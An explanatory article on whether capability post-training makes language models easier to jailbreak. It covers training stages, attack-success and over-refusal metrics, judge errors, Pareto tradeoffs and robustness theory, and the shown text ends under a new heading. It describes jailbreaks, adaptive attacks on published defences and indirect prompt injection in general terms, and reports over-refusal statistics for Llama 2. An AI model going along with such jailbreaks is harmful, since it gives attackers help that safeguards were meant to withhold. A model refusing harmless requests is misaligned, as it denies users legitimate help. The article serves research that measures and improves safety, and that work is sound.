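# Does making language models more capable in post-training make them easier to jailbreak?

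## Post-training, jailbreaks and the claim under test

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and developers turn it into a chat assistant through further training, called post-training. Some of this training makes the model more capable at following instructions, doing mathematics and writing code. Some of it teaches the model to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer used training or other safeguards to prevent. According to a common claim, making a model more capable makes it easier to jailbreak, and making it safer makes it less capable. If this is true in general, developers must choose between a useful model and a safe one, but if it is true only of models whose developers did too little safety work, doing more of that work would solve the problem.

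### How a chat model is made

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts a neural network's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet. Nearly all the computing for early chat models went into this stage. Pretraining OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work. Turning it into the assistant InstructGPT took about 65, less than 2% of that, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). That figure predates the reasoning training described below.

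Language models gain most of their abilities in pretraining. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of preference training, treats the later stages as mainly drawing out abilities that are already there. Dangerous abilities also come from pretraining. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) note in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that a pretrained model will readily provide information on illegal and harmful activities, because the internet is full of it. Safety training therefore has to teach the model to withhold knowledge it already has.

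Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the SFT dataset had roughly 13,000 prompts.

Preference training follows. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so labellers rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The developer then fits a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. In the usual form, the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally the model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more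 likely. The quantity to maximise is, on average,

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

for a prompt x and an answer y. Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the output distribution of one has moved from that of the other. The number β sets the price of moving. Without that price the model would drift towards answers unlike any that people had judged, where the reward model's scores mean little. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that for much of training the gain in reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence.

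Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but uses no reward model. For each pair of answers, training raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The frozen copy serves the same purpose as the KL term in RLHF.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a short program replaces the labellers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) defines a verifiable reward as one from "a simple deterministic function instead of large models", usually a plain right or wrong. The program checks whether the final number matches, whether the code runs correctly, or whether the text obeys a stated constraint. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model how much this can improve reasoning, and the method spread. The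 resulting reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Developers generally build them from finished chat models, without obviously changing the network's structure. The program doesn't check for harm, so nothing in this stage rewards a model for keeping refusals it learned earlier, unless the developer adds something that does.

Safety data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to answer similar harmless ones helpfully, and developers can add it at any of these stages. In SFT, it often pairs harmful prompts with refusals. In preference training, it consists of comparisons between replies. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the worse of two replies, which gave Bai and colleagues about 42,000 comparisons, separate from those they collected for helpfulness. Developers of reasoning models can add another round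 of training on example answers that first reason about whether the request is dangerous.

Developers can also leave out safety data, so a model can complete RLHF without being trained to refuse harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues allowed InstructGPT to comply with such requests and listed this as perhaps its greatest limitation. When the model was explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

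### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Suppose a library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels, and its developer has trained it never to reveal the murderer. The bot declines when a reader asks who did it, but it gives the name when another reader claims to be the book's translator, who needs to check the last chapter. The second reader's story is a jailbreak, and it would be a universal jailbreak if it worked for nearly every novel in the library.

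A tester sends the bot 100 plain requests for the murderer's name and 100 disguised ones. The bot reveals the name twice in the plain set and 30 times in the disguised set. Its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output, is 30%. Its unsafe rate, the share of all answers to forbidden requests, disguised or not, that reveal the secret, is 32 in 200, or 16%. If the bot also declines to tell a reader how many pages a novel has, that is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. A bot that refused every question would score zero on both of the other measures, so a low attack success rate means little unless we also know how the model handles ordinary questions.

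These rates are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the tester's methods. A tester who sends more plain requests gets a lower unsafe rate from the same bot, and one with better disguises gets a higher attack success rate. Anwar and colleagues argued in 2024 that the lack of standardised evaluation made jailbreak attacks hard to compare. An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each disguised attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, about 97%. Real attempts are not independent, because a bot that withstands one wording tends to withstand similar ones, but a patient attacker also learns from failures.

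Refusing a plain harmful request and resisting a determined attacker are therefore separate skills. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote that an assistant should politely refuse to help with a dangerous act and, ideally, also recognise disguised attempts to get such help. Plain refusal is easier because, as Bai and colleagues pointed out, a model can score very well on harmful prompts by learning to classify requests and giving a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". Resistance has to hold for every phrasing, language and pretext, and attackers can search for gaps after training has ended. A training stage could weaken resistance while leaving plain refusals intact, and a test made only of plain requests would miss the change.

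One reason to expect gaps in safety training is that it leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place. Several researchers whose work Anwar and colleagues review suspect that it adds little more than a thin wrapper around abilities from pretraining.

Some safeguards are separate from the model's weights. Wang and colleagues describe guard models, such as the Llama Guard series, that check text for harmful content separately from the chat model. Someone attacking a commercial product may have to get past both the model's own refusals and the filters around it, while someone who downloads the weights faces only the refusals. If post-training makes a model easier to jailbreak but its developer also strengthens the filters, the product as a whole can still become harder to jailbreak.

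### Where the phrase "alignment tax" came from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than chat assistants. The EA Forum's topic page *alignment tax* lists a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who claimed in its title that aligning an advanced AI adds significant development time, and a 2020 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano distinguished between getting developers to pay the tax and finding ways to reduce it. "Tax" here means any disadvantage of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. LessWrong's entry *alignment tax* includes extra developer time, extra computing and lost performance. It describes a scale from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a total tax, where aligning the system destroys its usefulness.

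Askell and colleagues tested the idea on language models in 2021, without any human feedback. They either gave the model a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 fictional conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, or trained it to behave as if the prompt were there. With the prompt, small models wrote worse Python code, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (weights) wrote better code. Scores on Lambada, a language benchmark, fell slightly, and the drop hardly depended on model size. The researchers warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance.

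The best-known example of an alignment tax came a few months later. After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and on translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's, though DROP, translation and a version of SQuAD still lagged. Raising β, to hold the model closer to its starting point, worked less well. It reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores. But InstructGPT was not trained to refuse. The experiment measured the effect of training a model to follow instructions in a style that labellers liked, so the results are almost no evidence of how much capability is lost by training a model to refuse.

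Bai and colleagues did train for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and compared the results with the raw pretrained models. Their small models lost capability, which they called a "severe" tax. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, the trained models did better than the raw ones when the prompt had no worked examples, and equally well when it did. The trivia benchmark TriviaQA was the only individual test on which they did worse. Asked whether alignment training compromises capability, the researchers answered "an almost-categorical no" for large models. They cautioned that the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and may have suited models of that size. Each run also trained helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a gain from helpfulness training could have hidden a small loss from harmlessness training.

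These results date from 2021 and 2022 and come from models trained without RLVR, and the vocabulary has changed since. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided the tax into lost performance, development effort and delay before release, and noted that refusing legitimate uses may be a performance tax that standard benchmarks miss. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, could find no mathematical definition of "alignment tax". Papers on reasoning models now tend to use the term "safety tax", which Wang and colleagues define as safety fine-tuning that will "inevitably sacrifice" general performance. That definition assumes a loss that experiments are supposed to test for. A more neutral definition, capability lost because of safety training, allows the loss to be zero.

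### Three claims in one

People who say that capability and safety trade off may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim that *safety training lowers capability* is the alignment tax in the neutral sense. A clean test measures the same skills in one model before and after training it on safety data alone. Training a second copy for just as long on neutral data also helps, because any extra training can disrupt a model's skills.

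*Capability training lowers safety.* To test this claim, researchers start with a model that refuses harmful requests, train it on mathematics, code or some other harmless task, and then repeat the same requests. They call the loss of safety "safety forgetting". Two earlier results show that a model trained to follow instructions will also follow harmful ones if its training includes no safety data. InstructGPT gave toxic answers, and Bai and colleagues found that models trained only for helpfulness were "far easier to red-team" (to provoke into harmful answers) than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Neither result is evidence of forgetting, because none of these instruction-following models had first been trained to refuse.

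The claim that more capable models are easier to jailbreak is about differences between models, so it could be true even if no model ever forgot anything. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed papers up to June 2025, thought that reasoning models seemed more vulnerable. They argued that the ability to follow instructions had spread to kinds of input that safety training had not reached, and that attackers were devising more heavily encrypted prompts to match the models' skill. A weaker model may resist such a prompt because it cannot understand it. This explanation is plausible, but ranking models by skill and attack success rate cannot isolate the effect of skill, because released models also differ in how much safety data their developers used, the filters around them and the attacks that testers tried. Even at the same attack success rate, a stronger model is more dangerous once jailbroken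 because it gives the attacker better help.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A developer might finish reasoning training, find that refusals have weakened, and restore them with another round of safety data, losing a point or two in mathematics. In that case, safety forgetting occurred but was reparable, and there was a small alignment tax. The loss in mathematics might have been unavoidable because the model was on the Pareto frontier, where no objective can improve without another getting worse, or a better mix of data might have prevented it. The before-and-after scores would be the same in both cases.

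## How to tell a real tradeoff from too little safety work

Scores from before and after training cannot show whether a loss of safety was avoidable, because that depends on how models that nobody has trained yet would score. Researchers who train for several goals at once use Pareto's terms from economics to compare their results with what was achievable.

### Dominance and the frontier

Give every trained model three scores: its capability C, where higher is better, and its attack success rate A and over-refusal rate R, where lower is better. Model x dominates model y if

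C(x) ≥ C(y), A(x) ≤ A(y) and R(x) ≤ R(y),

and at least one of these inequalities is strict. In other words, x is at least as good as y on every score and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no achievable model dominates it, and the Pareto frontier is the set of scores that Pareto optimal models get. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, give the same definitions for any number of objectives.

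It is hard to know what is achievable, because the formal definition covers every allowed setting of a network's weights, and nobody can search every setting of billions of weights. Researchers therefore draw the frontier from the models they have. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), for example, compares 21 models on over-refusal and on compliance with harmful requests. Its frontier consists of the models that no other evaluated model beats on both, so adding another model could move it. Every measured frontier depends in this way on the methods, data and computing power that someone has tried.

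A real tradeoff can be defined using A*(c, r), the lowest attack success rate achievable by a model with capability of at least c and over-refusal of at most r. Raising c while holding r fixed leaves fewer models to choose from, so A* can only rise or stay the same. There is a tradeoff between capability and safety only where A* rises. Researchers can only find upper bounds on A*, because training a model with a given attack success rate doesn't rule out a lower one.

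If a new model beats an old one on capability or jailbreak resistance and is no worse on the other, that proves the old model's shortcomings were avoidable. Even a hundred failed attempts to build such a model would only make a real tradeoff more likely, because the next method might still succeed.

Even three scores are a simplification, because safety and performance each have many dimensions, as Anwar and colleagues note. They add that an assistant built for doctors may face a different tradeoff from a general assistant that patients ask for medical advice. In 2024 they considered it an open question whether such tradeoffs are fundamental in language models.

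### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains version 1 of a chat model, then gives it months of extra training in mathematics and code, producing version 2. Attacks now succeed more often, so the developer retrains version 2 with more safety data. The table shows two possible outcomes, using invented numbers.

| Model | Capability | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 60 | 10% | 3% |
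| Version 2 | 75 | 25% | 3% |
| Retrained, outcome A | 75 | 8% | 3% |
| Retrained, outcome B | 75 | 8% | 12% |

Two versions of a model are never enough to show the frontier of achievable capability and safety. One of Versions 1 and 2 is more capable and the other is safer, which looks like a tradeoff, but the same pattern can appear even if the developer could have built a model far better than both in both respects.

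In outcome A, the retrained model dominates both earlier versions. The lowest known attack success rate for a capability of at least 75 drops from 25% to 8%. The lowest known rate for a capability of at least 60 is also 8%, because the retrained model meets that threshold too. Version 2's weakness was due to too little safety work. The retrained model may also be short of the frontier, and more safety data might improve it further.

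In outcome B, the retrained model resists attacks but refuses four times as many harmless requests, so it dominates neither version. It is unclear whether the extra refusals are unavoidable, because a different kind of safety data might bring over-refusal back to 3%.

A combined score can hide this kind of shift. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) uses the plain average of a safety score and an over-refusal score. If each score is 100 minus the corresponding rate, version 2 gets 86 and outcome B gets 90, even though users get many more needless refusals in outcome B.

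Detecting small differences also requires enough test prompts. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) calculate that a score from their 313 prompts has a margin of error of at most 4.6 percentage points at 90% confidence. For rates near 10%, the margin is closer to 3 points. The drop from 25% to 8% is far larger than that, but the difference between version 1's 10% and the retrained model's 8% could be due to chance.

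### Five tests

Researchers can run five tests to find out which kind of loss they are looking at.

| Test | Result that suggests an avoidable loss | Result that suggests a real tradeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the amount of safety data | Attack success falls while capability and over-refusal hold steady | Each further gain in safety costs capability or adds over-refusal |
| Change the training method | A new method produces a model that dominates the old one | Very different methods all stop at about the same scores |
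| Hold capability fixed | Equally capable models differ widely in attack success | The lowest attack success rate anyone reaches rises with capability |
| Check over-refusal | It stays level as attack success falls | It rises under every method that lowers attack success |
| Repeat at a larger scale | The loss shrinks as models grow | The loss persists or grows |

The first test is to change the amount of safety data and keep everything else the same. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with between 600 and 1,400 examples meant to prevent over-refusal, keeping the base model, training settings and validation set constant. It compared the mixtures on unsafe rate and over-refusal rate, and found the best balance at 1,200 examples of each type. A full test would also measure capability. If extra safety data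 changes nothing, then quantity was not the problem, and the next thing to check is the kind of data or the training method.

Changing the training method can improve a tradeoff that looked fixed. Safety examples often contain a stock refusal followed by the reason for it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and rarely compromised safety. Someone who had varied only the number of standard safety examples could have mistaken the effect of the stock refusals for an unavoidable tradeoff.

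*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares a new safety method for reasoning models with two earlier ones, SafeChain and R2D. SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. R2D refused most harmful requests but often made many more needless refusals, which is outcome B. The new method also refused most harmful requests and kept needless refusals relatively low, though in some settings they were still far from negligible.

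A researcher can hold capability fixed by saving copies of each model during training and comparing those with equal benchmark scores. Without this step, a safety method that makes the model less capable can look successful. If retraining cut version 2's attack success rate to 8% but also lowered its capability score to 65, we would still not know whether a model that scores 75 can be that safe.

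The size of the models tested matters because a small model may lack the capacity for two skills that a large model can have at once. If Bai and colleagues had tested only their small models, the results would have suggested a general tradeoff that their large models hardly showed. A finding of no harm at one size can also fail to hold at another. *Refuse without Refusal* tests no model above 80 billion parameters and lists this as a limitation.

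### Unequal attacks

All five tests assume that attack success rates are comparable across models, which is often untrue. Many researchers use a fixed list of published attacks. A model trained on those attacks or similar ones can score near zero even though a new attack still works, and this can hide a real loss of safety. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them over 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. In the invented example, the retrained model's 8% is weak evidence until attackers have worked as hard on that model as they did on version 2.

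Live attackers keep a test from becoming outdated, but they spread their effort unevenly. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition on indirect prompt injection, an attack related to jailbreaking in which people hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They could switch freely between anonymised models, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, which limits the distortion but doesn't remove differences in skill and persistence.

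The number of attempts per request can matter more than the attack itself. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier study that reported 89% success for one attack and 31% for a rival. The first attack had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed, while the second had a single attempt. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 independent attempts would produce at least one 98% of the time. A tester who allows version 2 more attempts than version 1 will therefore find an apparent loss of safety even if the two models are equally resistant.

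### Judges that disagree

When a study collects thousands of answers, researchers usually use a program to identify the successful attacks. The simplest kind searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on attacks that translate requests into less common languages, using three small open models and 50 requests. The phrase search gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing gave 2.7%. The researchers read one model's answers and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

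*PandaGuard* (2025) reports a similar gap. Its phrase-based judge barely agreed with its language-model judges, with agreement scores between 0.071 and 0.126 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Language-model judges make many mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four of them with 6,642 human labels. On answers from one Llama model, a judge called JailJudge ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing gives 50%. People labeled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so easy cases such as flat refusals were mostly missing. Judges should do better on an ordinary mixture of answers, but whether an attack worked depends on the difficult cases.

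Judge errors can create a tradeoff out of nothing if they differ between the models being compared. Let α be the true attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their illustration, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

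By the same formula, judge errors alone can produce the gap between versions 1 and 2. Suppose both have a true attack success rate of 10%, and the judge detects 90% of real successes. If it wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks on version 1 and 18% on version 2, the measured rates are about 10% and 25%. Capability training could plausibly cause such a difference because it changes how a model writes, including the length of its answers. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) found that common judges had different biases for four models derived from the same 7-billion-parameter original. Before-and-after experiments also compare models with a common origin. The paper recommends reporting results from several judges. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each model, which requires human labels from both versions.

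### Refusal counted as safety

A model that refuses more often can score better on safety without being any better at recognising danger. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) checks for this with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe questions made by changing a few words in the safe ones. A model can't do well on both sets by refusing everything or by answering everything.

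With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the prompt, it fully refused 14% of them. It fully complied with none of the unsafe questions in either case, so much of the over-refusal with the prompt added no safety by that measure. Partial refusals of unsafe questions rose from one to five without the prompt, so removing it looks slightly less safe if partial refusals count as failures. The unsafe questions were plain requests, so these results don't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

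The researchers labelled the answers by hand, partly because a phrase search makes errors here too. The search classed GPT-4's reply to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". They also warn that although failing XSTest reveals a weakness, passing it does not prove that a model is well calibrated. The test's questions are short, in English and limited to ten types. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists other over-refusal tests, including the larger OR-Bench, and notes that they mainly score each prompt on its own. These tests can therefore miss a model that answers a harmless question in one wording and refuses it in another.

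The opposite error occurs when a set of "harmful" prompts includes harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts and found that it included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, only one clearly did. Training that corrects over-refusal will appear to damage safety when measured on a set like this.

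### Models too weak to help

An attacker gains little from a model that agrees to help and then produces nonsense. Souly and colleagues designed the StrongREJECT benchmark to measure how useful an answer would be to the attacker. Its 313 forbidden prompts cover six kinds of harm, and each has an answer that someone with internet access could write and check. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

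(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer that contains nothing specific or convincing.

The researchers compared this score with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overstated the success of jailbreaks by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. StrongREJECT may not be that accurate for every attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a version of the StrongREJECT judge to flag harmful answers, and people then judged many of them harmless, even though their definition of harm was broader in one respect. They could count a factually wrong answer as harmful if the model had tried to comply.

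Souly and colleagues also found out why so many apparent jailbreaks yield useless answers. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any change in its score had to come from its ability to answer. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make the answers worse.

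A weak model can therefore get a low score either because it refuses or because it cannot do the task, and capability training can raise the score without changing how often the model refuses. Suppose a model complies with 25% of disguised harmful requests both before and after training in mathematics and code, while the average quality of those answers rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Its StrongREJECT score doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. The model has become more dangerous without losing any of its safety training. Researchers can separate the two effects by publishing the refusal rate and answer quality alongside the combined score.

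## What theory says about whether the tradeoff is unavoidable

The idea that making a model resistant to attack must make it worse at ordinary tasks comes from research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as cats and dogs. An attacker can change a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives the wrong answer. Adversarial training, which adds such altered pictures to the training data, makes a classifier more robust to these attacks but often less accurate on unaltered pictures. Theorists disagreed about whether this loss of accuracy was unavoidable, and a similar disagreement later arose over language models.

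### Image classifiers

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an invented task in which a classifier must lose accuracy to become robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and a mean of η times the class, where η is small, so a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η is 3/√d, that average has the right sign more than 99% of the time, so the most accurate classifiers rely on the weak features.

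Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 2η. The attacker leaves the strong feature alone and moves the mean of each weak feature from η to −η. An attacked example of class +1 with a correct strong feature then looks exactly like an ordinary example of class −1 with a misleading one. Such misleading examples make up 5% of ordinary data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It can classify attacked examples correctly only where it misclassifies the ordinary examples that look the same. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. Collecting more data doesn't raise the 19% limit, which comes from how the two classes overlap.

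In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether real pictures overlap like this. In four standard datasets, they measured the distance between each picture and the nearest picture of a different class, defined as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the closest test and training pictures of different classes were 0.220 apart, while attackers in experiments can usually change a pixel by only 0.031. After the researchers excluded a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, the gap was at least three times the usual attack size in every dataset.

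Suppose any two pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart. Then there is a classifier that is always correct, even when an attacker changes a picture by less than r. It picks the class that contains the nearest possible picture to the one it is given. A cat picture changed by less than r is still less than r from a cat picture and more than r from a picture of any other class, so the classifier still picks cat. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in image classification is not intrinsic.

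Building their classifier requires knowing every possible picture of every class, though, and networks trained in practice do much worse. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 94% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack, while the most robust method gave 84% and 49%. Some of that loss was avoidable. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the researchers added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. One robust method then improved from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered pictures and from 54% to 62% under attack. Ordinary training with dropout still did better on unaltered pictures, at 96.7%.

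*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that a shortage of data can produce the same tradeoff even when a perfect robust model exists. In its simplest example, a model must learn three weights to predict a weighted sum of three inputs. Suppose the true values of the first two weights are 1 and 0. The only training example determines just the third weight, and the training method picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to 0. Adding a correctly labelled example that shows the first two weights sum to 1 changes both to ½. This reduces the error in the first weight from 1 to ½ but increases the error in the second from 0 to ½. If the second input has five times the variance of the first, the overall squared error rises from 1 to 1.5. Enough further examples would determine all the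 weights and remove the tradeoff.

Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training to reduce the accuracy that adversarial training loses on unaltered inputs. They first train an ordinary classifier, use it to label many unlabelled pictures, and then do adversarial training on both these and the original labelled pictures. They proved that, for linear models without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this never makes predictions on unaltered inputs worse than the ordinary model's. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under attack. Adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures raised the scores to 91.8% and 58.5%, but ordinary training still scored higher on unaltered pictures, at 95.2%.

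The evidence on the role of data is mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training helped accuracy when data were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, and hurt it when data were plentiful. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) supports the data explanation and argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that also work on new images.

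### From pictures to refusals

These results do not carry over directly to language models, because someone writing a jailbreak can reword the whole message instead of changing it slightly. But harmful and harmless requests can still overlap. Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot the same question about how a poison affects the body, and ten of them want to hurt someone. If the chatbot has only the question to go on, it can't refuse those ten without also refusing the other 990. No training method can remove this tradeoff between harmful answers and over-refusal, though more information about the person asking might.

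A math problem, by contrast, looks nothing like a request for a poison, so no overlap prevents one model from solving the first and refusing the second. If training on math weakens the refusal, the cause must be how the model learns, since the same weights produce both answers.

### Fine-tuning with a safety constraint

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to train an already safe model on a new task. It measures safety and capability each by a loss gap, the difference between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. Loss is high when the model gives low probability to the desired answers.

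The first strategy mixes safety data into the training. The developer minimises

task loss + λ · safety loss,

where λ sets the weight on safety. People who fine-tune someone else's model often lack its original safety data and have to use a substitute. Chen and colleagues assume that log-probabilities are bounded and that the model is flexible enough to produce the desired answers. They then show that the safety gap is no larger than the sum of two parts (up to constant factors). One part shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, and the other depends on how much the substitute's prompts and answers differ from the originals.

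The capability gap is at most

λ · Σ D(x) · KL(safety answers to x ‖ task answers to x),

where D(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the safety data and the sum covers only prompts that can occur in both datasets. The researchers call this context overlap. If the safety data refuse a request to find a weakness in a program and the task data fulfil it, no model can match both.

The tradeoff disappears if the two datasets share no prompts, because the sum is then empty and the capability gap is zero for any λ. The developer can put as much weight on safety as they like without losing capability, and the only remaining safety gap comes from differences between the substitute data and the original.

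That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the model is flexible. The proof compares the trained model with one that gives the ideal task answer to every task prompt and the ideal safety answer to every other safety prompt. Some setting of the weights must produce all of these answers, and a small network may have no such setting. The proof also assumes that training finds the best solution.

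The second strategy uses no safety data and keeps the new weights within a distance ε of the safe model's weights. The safety gap can then grow by at most L · ε, where L measures how steeply the safety loss can change near the starting point. The flatter the safety loss is there, the farther the weights can move without much harm. The bound on capability depends on the slope and curvature of the task loss at the starting point.

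These results are all upper bounds on loss, so they guarantee that a developer can do at least this well. Proving that a tradeoff is unavoidable would require a lower bound showing that no developer can do better. "Fundamental" here refers to the factors that control the guarantees for two particular strategies.

The experiments have a similar limit, because they measured how well a model kept its general instruction-following and did not test refusals or jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general collection of instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated it as the safety data, though it covers tasks such as summarising and reasoning. As they varied λ from 0.1 to 0.9, a smaller task loss came with a larger loss on Orca. Code data, which overlaps little with Orca's prompts, gave the smallest capability gap, as the theory predicts.

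### When training bends towards the weights that matter

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on the damage to safety when a developer fine-tunes a model on a harmless task with no safety data. The theorem assumes that safety depends strongly on a small number of directions in the space of weights, that the first training steps point almost entirely away from those directions, and that the task's loss landscape curves so that later steps turn towards them.

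Under these conditions, movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time t, and the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴. Doubling training time in this early phase therefore multiplies the minimum loss of safety by about 16. Safety could seem stable for a while and then fail quickly, so a method that checked only the first steps would miss the danger.

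The researchers call the damage "structurally inevitable" under their conditions and add that better data curation cannot fix it. The claim about data curation goes beyond the theorem, which covers only gradient descent on the task loss. If the developer mixes in safety data, the safety loss rises as the weights drift, and its gradient pushes them back. The researchers also allow that methods that keep re-estimating the sensitive directions during training might avoid the damage. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a related idea for the reverse purpose, adjusting the gradients of safety training to protect general ability.

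It is also unclear whether real models meet the conditions. Springer and colleagues confirmed that safety is sensitive mainly to weight changes in a few directions. When they updated all the weights of two small models, a score for movement in those directions mostly separated the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. The score did not clearly separate them when the models were trained with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The curvature term in the third condition required too much computation to calculate, so the part of the theory that implies the damage is inevitable is untested.

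### A bound for training on checkable answers

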